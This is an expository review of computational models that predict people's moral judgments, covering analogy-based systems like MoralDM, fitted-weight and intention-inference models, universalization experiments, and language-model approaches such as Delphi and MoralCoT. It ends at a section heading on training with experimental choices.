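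The next test used all 12 scenarios from Ritov and Baron's first experiment, including eight that the researchers had to encode by hand. MoralDM got 11 right, as did analogy alone, while the rules alone got eight. In a scenario about Israeli settlements, the rules failed because the program's knowledge did not include Israeli land as a sacred value for Israelis. Analogy still produced the majority's answer because the scenario resembled others, such as one about a nature reserve.

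As Dehghani and colleagues describe this test, the program could compare each scenario with the other 11, all already solved. The rules could solve only eight of the 12, so at least some of the stored answers must have come from outside the program. The result shows that MoralDM can find a usable precedent when someone supplies the answers, but not that it could have built up that set of solved cases by itself.

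In a third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues examined how analogy improves with experience. From the eight dilemmas in the first test, they made all 254 (2⁸ − 2) case libraries that included at least one dilemma and left at least one out. They ran the analogy module on the dilemmas missing from each library. As the number of stored cases increased, correct answers increased (a correlation of 0.97) and failures to answer decreased (−0.95). Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically reliable.

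The correlations are so high partly because they are calculated from only seven averages, one for each library size. With seven stored cases, the module faces only eight tests, one for each dilemma left out, so an error rate of 25% means two wrong answers. The module clearly learned to answer more often, but the results don't show that it made fewer mistakes. A larger memory also gives a program more chances to find a misleading match.

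### Generalizing from several cases

In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) set out to solve the problem of misleading matches. A person who knows one of the bomb stories and hears the other will probably be reminded of the first, because both involve a restaurant, a bomb and nine guests. But people judge the two stories differently, so copying the answer from the first would be wrong.

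They solve this by merging similar cases into a generalization, using a program called SAGE. It keeps all the facts from the merged cases, replaces the differing people and objects with abstract ones, and records how often each fact occurred. A fact that appears in only one of four cases gets a probability of 0.25. When the program later compares a new dilemma with the generalization, it ignores facts below a set probability. As the program merges more cases, details such as the restaurant drop out and the shared causal structure remains.

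Blass and Forbus also replaced MoralDM's search through its entire memory, which they considered unrealistic as a model of people and too slow for a large memory. Their system first makes a quick, rough comparison that picks out up to three cases, then runs SME on those. This follows evidence that people remember cases based on surface similarity but reason from them based on structural similarity.

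They tested the system on eight of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas, which form four pairs like the two bomb stories. They left out MoralDM's other dilemmas because the right answer to all of them was to do nothing, so a system could score well by chance. For each dilemma, they trained the system on every subset of the other seven. Retrieval from generalizations did exactly as well as an exhaustive search for the best individual match, whose score they treated as the highest attainable. Its accuracy also improved more as training sets grew than the accuracy of retrieval from individual cases did. The overall difference between the retrieval methods fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

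The system could only give the right answer or none, because it rejected any match that implied something known to be false about the new dilemma. Before any comparison, explicit rules recorded whether each action involved a sacred value, how many people it affected and whether it used the harm as a means. For example, if the system tries to apply the case of the guest thrown onto the bomb to the case of the bomb thrown onto the patio, the match implies that the harm is a means. The recorded facts contradict this, so the system rejects the match and moves on. The rules therefore perform much of the moral analysis, and analogy finds a solved case with the same features. Blass and Forbus leave learning those features to future work.

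They classify the dilemmas by the principle of double effect, though they acknowledge that later experiments, including those by Greene and colleagues, count against it. In these eight dilemmas, the harm is a means whenever the agent acts on the victim and a side effect whenever the agent acts on the threat. The system would do equally well with either distinction, so its success doesn't show which one people use.

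In *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, Blass (2016) proposed extending the approach by chaining analogies. One remembered case would supply a commonsense fact about the story, and that fact would help find the next case. The system would also learn a person's moral norms by interacting with that person. In supplementary material to the earlier paper, Blass and Forbus discuss having machines follow their owners' norms, with an exception for criminals and psychopaths, which is one answer to the normative question of which judgments a machine should act on.

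### Double effect as a program, and coherence

Some researchers use rules without remembered cases. A 2007 system by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, written as a prospective logic program, works out the possible consequences of its options before choosing one. Its only moral principle is double effect. Dehghani objects that this is just one of five main principles in MoralDM, and that relying on it alone severely limits the cases the system can solve.

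He is describing a competitor, but the convoy case supports his objection. The 100 deaths are a side effect of feeding the second camp, and the benefit is ten times the harm, so double effect permits diverting the convoy. A program with only that principle can't explain why most people refused. Double effect does better with the footbridge dilemma, where it forbids the push. MoralDM's preference for inaction accounts for the refusals in the convoy case and a double-effect rule accounts for those in the footbridge case, so a model that has to predict judgments in both needs something from each.

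Dehghani also criticises deontic logic, a formal language for obligation, permission and prohibition that other researchers have used to build ethical robots. Some versions produce paradoxes. For example, the duty to help Jones, who has been robbed, implies that Jones ought to be robbed. More recent versions fix some of these paradoxes, but a more basic problem for predicting people's judgments is that deontic logic formalises what agents ought to do, and people's answers to dilemmas may not follow it.

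In MoralDM, reasoning runs in one direction, from the facts to the decision. Holyoak and Powell (2019), in *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction*, argue that emotions, beliefs, values and moral principles influence one another until they form a coherent whole, at least partly outside awareness. A program can represent this as a network in which "save the most lives" supports diverting the convoy, "do not kill" supports leaving it alone, and the two options suppress each other. The program repeatedly updates the strength of every element until the strengths stop changing.

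Influence in such a network can also run backwards. Someone who starts to favour leaving the convoy alone may come to doubt that the food would really save 1,000 people, and the doubt then strengthens the refusal. This would explain why participants in Greene and colleagues' experiments who disapproved of an act also tended to expect it to go badly. MoralDM cannot produce this effect, because it treats the facts of the story as fixed. A drawback of coherence models is that the modeller must choose the strength of many links, and with enough freedom to adjust them, can fit almost any pattern of answers.

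### Explanations, coverage and disagreement

MoralDM has the practical advantage that anyone can inspect how it reached a decision. Its record of the convoy dilemma includes the sacred value it found, the relation between the utilities and the rule it applied. Dehghani contrasts this with neural networks that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable but can't produce a reasonable explanation. The record also helps people find errors, as the problem with k shows. But it explains only the program's decision. Blass and Forbus point to evidence that people often judge quickly and find their justifications afterwards, so a model could match people's answers but reach them in a quite different way.

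MoralDM also needs very few examples. Its analogy module could give useful answers with seven stored dilemmas because each one contains detailed causal information that a person has checked. The same detail makes the system laborious to extend, since every new topic may require additions to the list of sacred values and new rules for recognising harm. One rule in the dissertation identifies the victim of an action by checking for paraplegia, the injury in Waldmann and Dieterich's virus story. Dehghani and colleagues consider it psychologically implausible to write special rules for individual cases, and hoped to derive the rules automatically by analogy.

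MoralDM's most serious limitation as a model of human judgment is that it gives a single answer. It predicts "do nothing" for the convoy, and would do so whether 55% or 95% of people refused to divert it. A modeller could run the program once for each participant, using that person's own sacred values, and count how often it predicts "do nothing". But two people with the same sacred values and the same stored cases would still get the same answer. Since most of Bartels and Medin's students held a protected value for human life, this method would miss much of their disagreement about the convoy.

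## Building a model from fitted weights and inferred intentions

Unlike MoralDM, a model with numerical weights can predict what percentage of people will choose each option. The modeller estimates the weights from people's answers instead of writing a rule for each new topic. The modeller still has to decide what gets a weight and how to count it, and these decisions can change the predictions as much as the weights do.

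### A fixed penalty for acting

The simplest repair to the utilitarian baseline is the penalty for causing harm by acting, here written θ and kept the same in every dilemma. If acting saves S people and kills H, and V(n) is the value of n lives, the chance of acting is

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(S) − V(H) − θ)))

Suppose that 30% of participants divert the convoy, saving 1,000 people and killing 100. The formula gives 30% when β(V(S) − V(H) − θ) equals ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. A modeller who counts every life equally and sets β to 0.01 therefore needs a θ of about 985 lives. In a new dilemma where acting saves 200 people and kills 50, the gain of 150 lives is far below the penalty θ, and the model predicts that about 0.02% of people will act.

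Another modeller uses the natural logarithm of the number of lives, so that each extra life adds less than the one before. This is one way to represent quantity insensitivity. With β at 1, a θ of about 3.15 fits the same 30%, but the prediction for the new dilemma is about 15%. The scale chosen for lives matters as much as the penalty here, and so does β:

| Value of lives | β | θ | Save 1,000, kill 100 | Save 200, kill 50 | Save 10,000, kill 1,000 |
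|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 0.01 | 985 | 30% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |
| Number of lives | 0.001 | 1,747 | 30% | 17% | 99.9% |
| Logarithm of lives | 1 | 3.15 | 30% | 15% | 30% |

All three versions fit the convoy result exactly, because one percentage cannot determine both β and θ. The last two also nearly agree about the smaller dilemma. They differ most when all the numbers are ten times larger. On the logarithmic scale only the ratio of lives matters, and θ means that half of participants will act once acting saves about 23 times as many people as it kills. To choose between these versions, a modeller needs answers to several dilemmas with widely different numbers.

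### Estimating one person's weights from a few answers

Kim and colleagues fitted weights to answers from the Moral Machine. Their model multiplies the count of each attribute, such as "old" or "female", by a weight and adds up the results to get an option's value, u. The chance that a person makes the car swerve is then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(swerve) − u(stay))))

There is no separate β, because making all the weights larger has the same effect.

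The model gives each person their own weights for 18 attributes, but a session on the website has only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate 18 weights with any confidence. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's weights together with the distribution of weights in their group. It treats a person's weights as a random draw from a normal distribution around the group average. When someone's answers provide little evidence about a weight, the estimate stays near the group average, and it moves away as they answer more dilemmas.

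An invented example with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose that the group's average weight on youth is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One person's answers suggest a weight of 2.0, but there are so few of them that this estimate has a variance of 0.75. The model weights each number by one over its variance:

(1.0/0.25 + 2.0/0.75) / (1/0.25 + 1/0.75) = 1.25

If more answers reduced the second variance to 0.25, the estimate would rise to 1.5. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about an infant changes the estimate of how much that person values pregnant women.

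To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 users and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. This is a held-out test, meaning a test on cases or people that the modeller did not use to build or fit the model. The three simpler models for comparison were:

- one set of weights for everyone, with a weight for each type of character
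- one set of weights for everyone, with a weight for each attribute
- separate attribute weights for each person, with no information about the group

The hierarchical model's accuracy improved steadily as the sample grew, and it outperformed the simpler models. The third simpler model did not improve, since it learns nothing about a new person from other people's answers. Kim and colleagues graph the accuracies without giving the figures. The test supports sharing information between people, but it leaves out the utilitarian baseline, so it does not measure how much the attributes improve predictions over a plain count of lives. The model was also tested on new answers from people it had already seen, which are easier to predict than the answers of strangers.

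Response times offer another check on the model. A group of 1,727 users in the United States answered more quickly when the model gave a probability far from 50%, as expected if similar totals make a choice hard. A person who follows a strict rule would not need to compare totals, so a quick answer to a dilemma with nearly equal totals would count against the model.

### Working out what the agent intended

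Counts of attributes leave out why the agent acted. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) adds the agent's intentions to the model. It represents a dilemma as an influence diagram, which links the agent's possible choices to events and those events to gains and losses. A program finds the plan with the highest expected value for the agent, then deletes an outcome from the diagram and finds the best plan again. If the plan changes, the agent intended that outcome; otherwise, it was a side effect.

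In the switch dilemma, deleting the death of the worker on the side track does not change the agent's decision to divert the trolley, but deleting the rescue of the five removes the reason for it. In the loop dilemma, the plan needs the trolley to hit the man but does not need him to die, so in the model the agent intends the hit and not the death. Asking only whether the rescue would succeed without the victim would not separate the two.

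The model evaluates whole plans rather than single acts. Suppose one switch diverts a trolley away from one person and towards five, and a second switch farther along can send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible by itself, but the model assumes that the agent also intends to throw the second, in which case nobody dies.

Observers rarely know what an agent wants, so the program has to infer it. It repeatedly invents an agent with random desires and norms, works out what that agent would do, and keeps only the agents who would have done what the real agent did. The share of the remaining agents who wanted to harm someone gives the probability of harmful intent, h. If d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, the model's prediction is

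permissibility = 0.8 / (1 + exp(−7(0.3 − h))) + 0.2 / (1 + exp(−0.3d))

When an agent saves five people and kills one, d is 4. The model predicts that about 80% of people will call the act permissible if h is 0.1, and 31% if h is 0.5, even though the outcome is the same.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 online participants, who read that a man called Hank had thrown a switch. Across 11 scenarios, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants approved more when Hank saved more people and killed fewer. They disapproved more when he killed his brother than when he killed a stranger to save the same number, and they found saving his brother less acceptable as more strangers died as a result. They also inferred different motives from the same act. If Hank killed two strangers to save one, participants tended to think that he wanted to kill them.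 If he killed two strangers to save his brother, they thought he was putting a loved one first.

The model's predictions correlated with average answers at 0.97, or at 0.95 with only three free parameters. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not test these parameters on new cases. All 11 arrangements used the plain side track, where the rescue never requires the victim, so the high correlation is evidence about guessing motives and not about harm as a means. For the loop case, they cite the earlier finding that later experiments failed to reproduce. For an agent who puts loved ones first, the fitted model counts a brother as 30 strangers. No arrangement had more than five strangers, so a duty to protect one's brother no matter how many strangers were at risk would fit about as well.

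The model also does not explain why some people may consider diverting the convoy permissible and still refuse to do it. The 100 deaths are a side effect, and 900 more people survive if you divert the convoy. The formula gives 91% here, its maximum even when observers see no harmful intent.

### Learning how much other people count

The 30 strangers in that model are a number that the modeller chose to fit one relationship. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, derive such numbers from a few general principles. They start with a purely selfish agent, then add other people's welfare:

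value to agent = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (α₁ × welfare of person 1 + α₂ × welfare of person 2 + …)

γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent cares about others. Each α is the weight on a particular person, which is the sum of the weights of all the agent's relationships with that person, plus a term for anything else, such as affection. The five possible relationships are kinship, shared group membership, a direct history of mutual help, membership in a wider cooperative community, and simply being another person. The weight on oneself, which determines γ, is the sixth principle.

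An invented agent might put a weight of 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on the group and 0.1 on all people. A brother in the same group then counts for 0.7, a stranger in the group for 0.3 and an outsider for 0.1. Given equal harms, this agent will save the brother instead of two strangers from the group, but not instead of three. Swapping the weights on kin and all people leaves the brother at 0.7 but raises each stranger in the group to 0.6, so the agent will now save two strangers instead of the brother. The model can therefore make predictions about new people, given their relationship to the agent.

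Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the same hierarchical method to explain how a child might learn these weights by watching others. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, the learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by relatives and members of its own group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained very uncertain about the other group's. A researcher who collects most of the data from one community will likewise be uncertain about the weights of others.

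The learner must also set its own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people move towards the values of those they care about and adjust their principles to match their feelings about individuals. Someone who cares little about outsiders but befriends one may come to value that person's whole group more. This could explain why moral attitudes sometimes change within a generation. Their simulations show that the mechanism could work, but they are not evidence that children learn this way.

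Everyone in the convoy dilemma is a stranger to you, so the model gives each person the same weight and favours diverting the convoy. The model explains whose welfare matters more, but it attaches no value to the act of causing harm.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People sometimes object to an act that harms nobody. Many think it wrong to skip voting in a national election, for example, though one vote almost never changes the result. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people use universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. The words "felt free" matter. It would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but letting everyone choose the job is harmless because few people want it.

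The model compares the total welfare U when nobody does something with the total when all n people who want to do it go ahead:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(U(0) − U(n)) + b))

The constant b sets how readily people accept an act when the two totals are equal. None of this depends on the actual outcome, so an experimenter can hold that outcome fixed and change only n.

In the main experiment, 20 people fish sustainably on a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, no harm is done, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse. One of them, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. Of about 600 participants, 76% found it acceptable for him to use it when none of the others were interested. Only 44% did when all the others would have liked to use it but had decided not to. The fish are safe in both versions, so a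 model based on actual outcomes predicts no difference.

A second experiment tested whether participants were instead inferring a social norm from the others' restraint. The other 19 always refrained because of a personal commitment to traditional methods, and the experimenters varied whether heavy use of the hook could harm the fish. With no possible harm, 93% accepted John's choice, compared with 51% when too many users would destroy the fish population. An inferred norm would not explain this difference, because the others behaved the same way in both cases. In a third experiment, John runs a tour boat and would not suffer if the fish died. People still judged him more harshly when many others were interested, which suggests that they consider everyone's welfare, not just his.

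To test the formula itself, Levine and colleagues had participants judge the story with six different values of n. Of the participants, 55% always accepted John's choice, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answer, mostly near the number of users at which harm would begin. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to this last group. It fitted better when U came from other participants' estimates of how well things would go than when it came from the numbers in the story. The Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 609 with the estimates and 621 without.

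A model of the whole sample therefore has to mix strategies. If 55% always accept, 18% always reject and 27% universalize perfectly, acceptance should be 82% when few people are interested and 55% when many are. Acceptance in the first experiment started lower but fell by a similar amount, from 76% to 44%. Some of those who always rejected the act may have been judging it by its outcomes, since about 15% of the people who estimated U thought that even one user would make things worse. These percentages also depend on who remained in the sample. For the moral judgments in the first, second and six-value experiments, the experimenters excluded between 39% and 50% of participants for failing control questions, which included checks that they accepted the story's premises.

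The formula is harder to apply to the convoy because the modeller must decide which rule to universalize. The result might be good if everyone felt free to send food where it would save the most lives, but no camp could rely on a delivery if everyone felt free to redirect food already promised to someone else. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that one act can fall under many possible rules and leave open how to choose among them. Until someone solves that problem, the modeller can also tailor the model to the answer by choosing the rule.

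### When people may break a rule

Universalization can also help explain when people think an existing rule doesn't apply. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 301 people about cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one of the 25 scenarios, a customer who is already eating soup drops his spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar or a passenger's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

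Acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees, even across cases where the person cutting wanted the main service that the line was for. A strict rule against cutting would have produced uniformly low acceptance, and a rule with a simple exception would have divided the cases into two clear sets. Participants also rated how each case would affect the person cutting, various people in the line and everyone together, and how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in line. This last rating correlated most strongly with their moral judgments.

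Half of the participants gave these ratings before their moral judgments and half afterwards. The judgments were about the same in either order, so the rating questions probably did not cause the pattern. But people who had already decided that cutting was wrong may have rated its effects to match. A better test would change the effects of universal cutting directly, as the fishing experiments did.

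Awad and colleagues turn their results into a diagram called a SEP-net, which has layers for the scenario, a person's evaluations of it, and their preference. A direct arrow from scenario to preference represents a quick rule, such as "never cut at the airport". A path through the evaluations represents slower reasoning about effects or about what everyone could accept. They include a direct arrow from location because judgments about the airport differed from those about the other locations. However, the reasons for cutting also differed between locations, so the airport itself may not have caused the difference in judgments. The paper describes how the factors depend on one another but does not report how accurately a SEP-net predicts new judgments.

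Both studies draw on contractualism, the theory that right and wrong depend on principles that free and equal people could agree to. For instance, it may be acceptable to take some coffee from a colleague's desk without asking if you know they would agree. Levine and colleagues suggest that someone who universalizes may be simulating a negotiation ("virtual bargaining"), but say that their experiments can't show this.

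The difference matters because a bargain need not maximise the total benefit. Suppose one plan gives two people benefits of 10 and 1, and another gives each person 5. A utilitarian sum favours the first plan, by 11 to 10. A standard model of bargaining, the Nash product, multiplies the benefits and favours the second, by 25 to 10. A modeller could use either rule to calculate U in the universalization formula, and testing both on dilemmas with unequal benefits would show which fits people's judgments better.

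Later work develops the contractualist side. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares utilitarianism and contractualism as rival accounts of compromise. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Levine and others on virtual bargaining as a method of moral judgment, but its title is a claim about how AI systems should behave. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) is also meant for applications such as chatbots and social robots. It represents virtual bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons and uses the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. A chatbot could follow this procedure faithfully and still predict people's judgments badly, so such a proposal must be tested separately against people's answers.

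*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a possible reason why people mix strategies. Considering more people and tracing consequences further both take effort, so anyone with limited time must do less of one to do more of the other. Two people with the same values could then disagree because one considers everyone on the lake and the other thinks only about what John's hook will do. In this framework, rules and agreements are practical shortcuts towards an ideal calculation of long-run value. This proposal is theoretical, and it raises the question of whether all these models are fundamentally utilitarian.

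### Is a weighted sum still utilitarian?

In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) objects that adding up weights into a total utility is a utilitarian way of deciding, and so assumes too much about how people think. Sivill applied Kim and colleagues' model to a German study in which 201 people drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose between two lanes, hitting whatever was in the one they chose. The model predicted 82% of held-out choices.

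Sivill then added a measure of deontological belief. After driving, participants had rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. The new version started each person's weights halfway between the group average and these ratings, and its accuracy rose to 85.5%. Sivill takes this as support for the view that people balance outcomes against rules, but notes that the results varied widely between subsets of the data.

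A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the ratings give the model extra information about each person, which would probably help whether or not they measure belief in rules. Participants also gave the ratings after making their choices, so the ratings may describe what they had just done. The improved model still adds up weights, so its success can't show that the additive form is wrong.

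Sivill's criticism of the statistics has better support. Kim and colleagues assume that people's weights cluster closely around a group average, and relaxing this assumption improved accuracy on the German data. The assumption could matter because, in the fishing experiments, people who always accept, always reject or universalize do not form a single cluster. Sivill also applied the model to 20 more varied dilemmas. Accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven, then fell, and with 11 the program failed to reach a solution. How well a weighted sum works depends on which features it includes, although researchers can use neural networks to look for ones they have missed.

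The additive form commits a modeller to very little. If a person has consistent preferences among a set of options, a modeller can describe them as if they were maximising some utility by giving higher numbers to the options they prefer. A person who refuses to kill even to save a million people looks the same in the data as one who gives killing a penalty equal to two million lives. The baseline is utilitarian only because it values outcomes alone, so adding θ to the sum lets the model represent a rule about acts.

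In *A subjective utilitarian theory of moral judgment*, Cohen and Ahn (2016), by contrast, defend a utilitarian explanation. They claim that people choose what they value most, and that apparent departures from utilitarianism arise because these values are subjective. This fits the case of Hank's brother well, since many people value a brother above a stranger.

This explanation is less convincing for the convoy. The refugees in both camps are anonymous, and 1,000 of them should be worth at least as much as 100 on any reasonable scale, so the values of lives alone cannot produce a majority of refusals. They also cannot explain why fewer people accept the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma, since the same number of strangers live and die in both.

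The theory could also fit the data by including a subjective value on not pushing anyone, but it would then be equivalent to a sum with θ in it, and the dispute would be mostly about the word "utilitarian". To test the narrower claim that the values of lives are enough, an experimenter could first measure how much people value different lives in choices where nobody has to cause harm, such as which of two groups to rescue from a fire. The model would then use those values, unchanged, to predict answers to the convoy and footbridge dilemmas. The narrower claim would fail if the model needed an extra penalty for these cases.

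Other changes to the dilemmas would separate the remaining views:

| Change to the dilemma | Values on lives only | Values on lives and acts | Universalization or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same deaths come from pushing someone instead of throwing a switch | No change | Acceptance falls | Depends on the rule people consider |
| More people want to do the same, but none of them will | No change | No change | Acceptance falls once universal freedom would cause harm |
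| The person who will be harmed agrees to it | No change | No change unless consent has its own weight | Acceptance rises if people reason about agreement |
| The number saved rises from ten to a million | Acceptance rises | Acceptance eventually rises past any finite penalty | Depends on what people would agree to |

Adding a third option would be another test. With fixed values, the softmax formula implies that a new option leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. Suppose that, in the footbridge case, half the people push the man and half do nothing. If they are also given the option of jumping in front of the trolley themselves, some from each group should choose it, leaving equal numbers who push and who do nothing. If most of those who jump would otherwise have pushed, a model that sums the same weights for everyone is wrong. The experimenter would need each person's answers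 with and without the extra option, because a mixture of people with different weights can also change the overall ratio.

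## Using language models to predict moral judgments

A model with fitted weights can use only the features its modeller chose in advance. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text, can take the convoy story as input just as Ritov and Baron wrote it. Its training text also contains many moral opinions. Kwon and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply features for a separate formula, but a language model can also predict the judgments directly.

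### Three ways to get a prediction

A modeller can use a language model to predict moral judgments in three ways. They can train it on short descriptions of situations, paired with people's verdicts, to produce the verdict from the description. They can leave a general model unchanged and put the dilemma in a prompt, the text that the model responds to. Or they can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further, on the choices that individual participants made in psychology experiments.

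These methods differ in what they push the model to get right. Suppose that 63% of participants refuse to divert the convoy, and let p be the probability that the model gives to refusing. If the modeller fine-tunes on individual choices, the usual penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is

−0.63 ln(p) − 0.37 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.63, so the training rewards the correct percentage. If the modeller trains only on the majority's answer, the penalty is −ln(p), which is lowest when p is 1. A model trained this way does best by ignoring the people who disagreed.

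Prompting involves no such training target. A modeller can run the same prompt many times and count the answers, but the counts measure only the variability of the model's own answers. If the model refuses in nine runs out of ten, the share of people who would refuse need not be 90%.

### Delphi's training judgments

The best-known system trained on collected judgments is Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a model of everyday moral sense. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the aim more narrowly as predicting the moral judgments of US participants.

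Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets into 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday situations. The others come from short narratives, simple ethical scenarios and offensive social media posts. Delphi is built on UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that was further trained to answer commonsense questions.

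The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate opinions Delphi learned from. Jiang and colleagues made 478,000 of the examples by pairing statements such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with reversed versions ("it is rude to…"), labelling the originals "yes" and the reversals "no". They also varied punctuation and grammar so that Delphi would cope with untidy input. These steps train the model to handle different wordings but add no new human judgments.

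Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the annotators, but according to the demographics reported with the original datasets, most were educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi therefore predicts the judgments of a fairly narrow group, however many examples it was trained on.

For each situation, Delphi returns a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short comment such as "it's rude". Like MoralDM, it does not estimate how many people would disagree.

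### How accurate Delphi is

Delphi scored 92.8% on situations it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general model from 2020, and 79.5% for GPT-4. The scores for Delphi and GPT-3 are the percentage of answers that a majority of three crowdworkers judged plausible, on a sample of 1,000 situations. People can find an answer plausible even if they would have given a different one, so these scores may be higher than if the answers had been compared with ones people gave independently.

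The gap between Delphi and the general models also partly reflects familiarity with the task. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-4's prompt had none, so its score probably understates what it could do. Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test after training on only 0.1% of its examples, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. Most of the test situations must therefore be easy for a model that already has some common sense, and the rest of the data mainly helps with the harder ones.

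A better test of contextual factors is to add a detail and see whether the verdict changes. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations with different amounts of context, and Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate on them than GPT-3. When a detail changed the judgment, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the change. The researchers chose the situations themselves, and few resemble the dilemmas in the earlier sections, where people must weigh one serious harm against another.

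### Delphi's failures

The public found more difficult cases through the demonstration website, which had received more than four million queries by the time of a revised preprint. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily visitors obtained racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal answers. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept terms and conditions. Delphi also handled large numbers oddly. It called spending $15 on Christmas presents for your children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful.

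The model also had trouble judging illegal acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' example that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. An emergency might make it acceptable, so a rule that always condemns running a red light would not fix the problem.

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities and tested Delphi on statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and with about 6% of those concerning socioeconomic status. Disagreement fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Delphi may therefore have failed some of the original statements because it treated them as descriptions of the world, where poor people's rights often go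 unprotected. The test compares Delphi's answers with a normative standard, that everyone has these rights, rather than with human answers, so a model that accurately predicted prejudiced people's judgments would fail it.

Delphi's judgments also reflect little knowledge of customs outside the United States. It correctly labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

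Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to improve Delphi. Delphi+ is also trained on about 200,000 crowdsourced answers to queries from the public website, many of them about gender and race. This reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid brings back explicit rules. It rephrases a situation, splits it into parts, and judges the parts using both Delphi and ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program then looks for the set of verdicts that breaks the fewest logical constraints, much as in a coherence model.

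Delphi-Hybrid adds rules to Delphi to prevent serious moral errors. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on extreme queries from the public, such as committing genocide to create jobs, but 2.0% worse at predicting crowdworkers' judgments of the ordinary test situations. Developers who want a system that both avoids serious errors and predicts people's judgments need to measure the two separately.

### Prompting a model through the steps of a theory

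A general language model can predict moral judgments without being trained on a dataset like Delphi's, and a psychological theory can guide its prompt. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 scenarios in which someone breaks a rule by cutting in line, damaging a neighbour's property or jumping into a pool. Each scenario comes with people's judgments of whether the act was acceptable. The set is hard for a model that has only learned that cutting in line is bad, because people often allow exceptions.

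The MoralCoT method prompts a language model with questions drawn from contractualist accounts of moral judgment. The questions cover whether the act breaks a rule, what the rule is for, who would be worse off and who would be better off, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The model answers these before generating a verdict, and its answers stay in the text so that it can use them for the verdict.

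Jin and colleagues applied these steps to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and compared the results with those of seven existing models, including Delphi and InstructGPT without the steps. MoralCoT beat the best of them by 6.2 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It still made many errors. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites the work as evidence that models fail to apply rules flexibly in new situations.

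The improvement is modest support for the theory at best. The steps direct the model's attention to relevant facts, which could help even if people reach their verdicts differently. The model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that determines its answer. A more direct test of the theory would compare MoralCoT with an equally long set of questions based on a rival theory, such as questions only about total welfare. Kwon and colleagues later found that GPT-4 did well on scenarios of this kind without such steps, so findings about 2022 models may not apply to newer ones.

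### Training on choices from experiments

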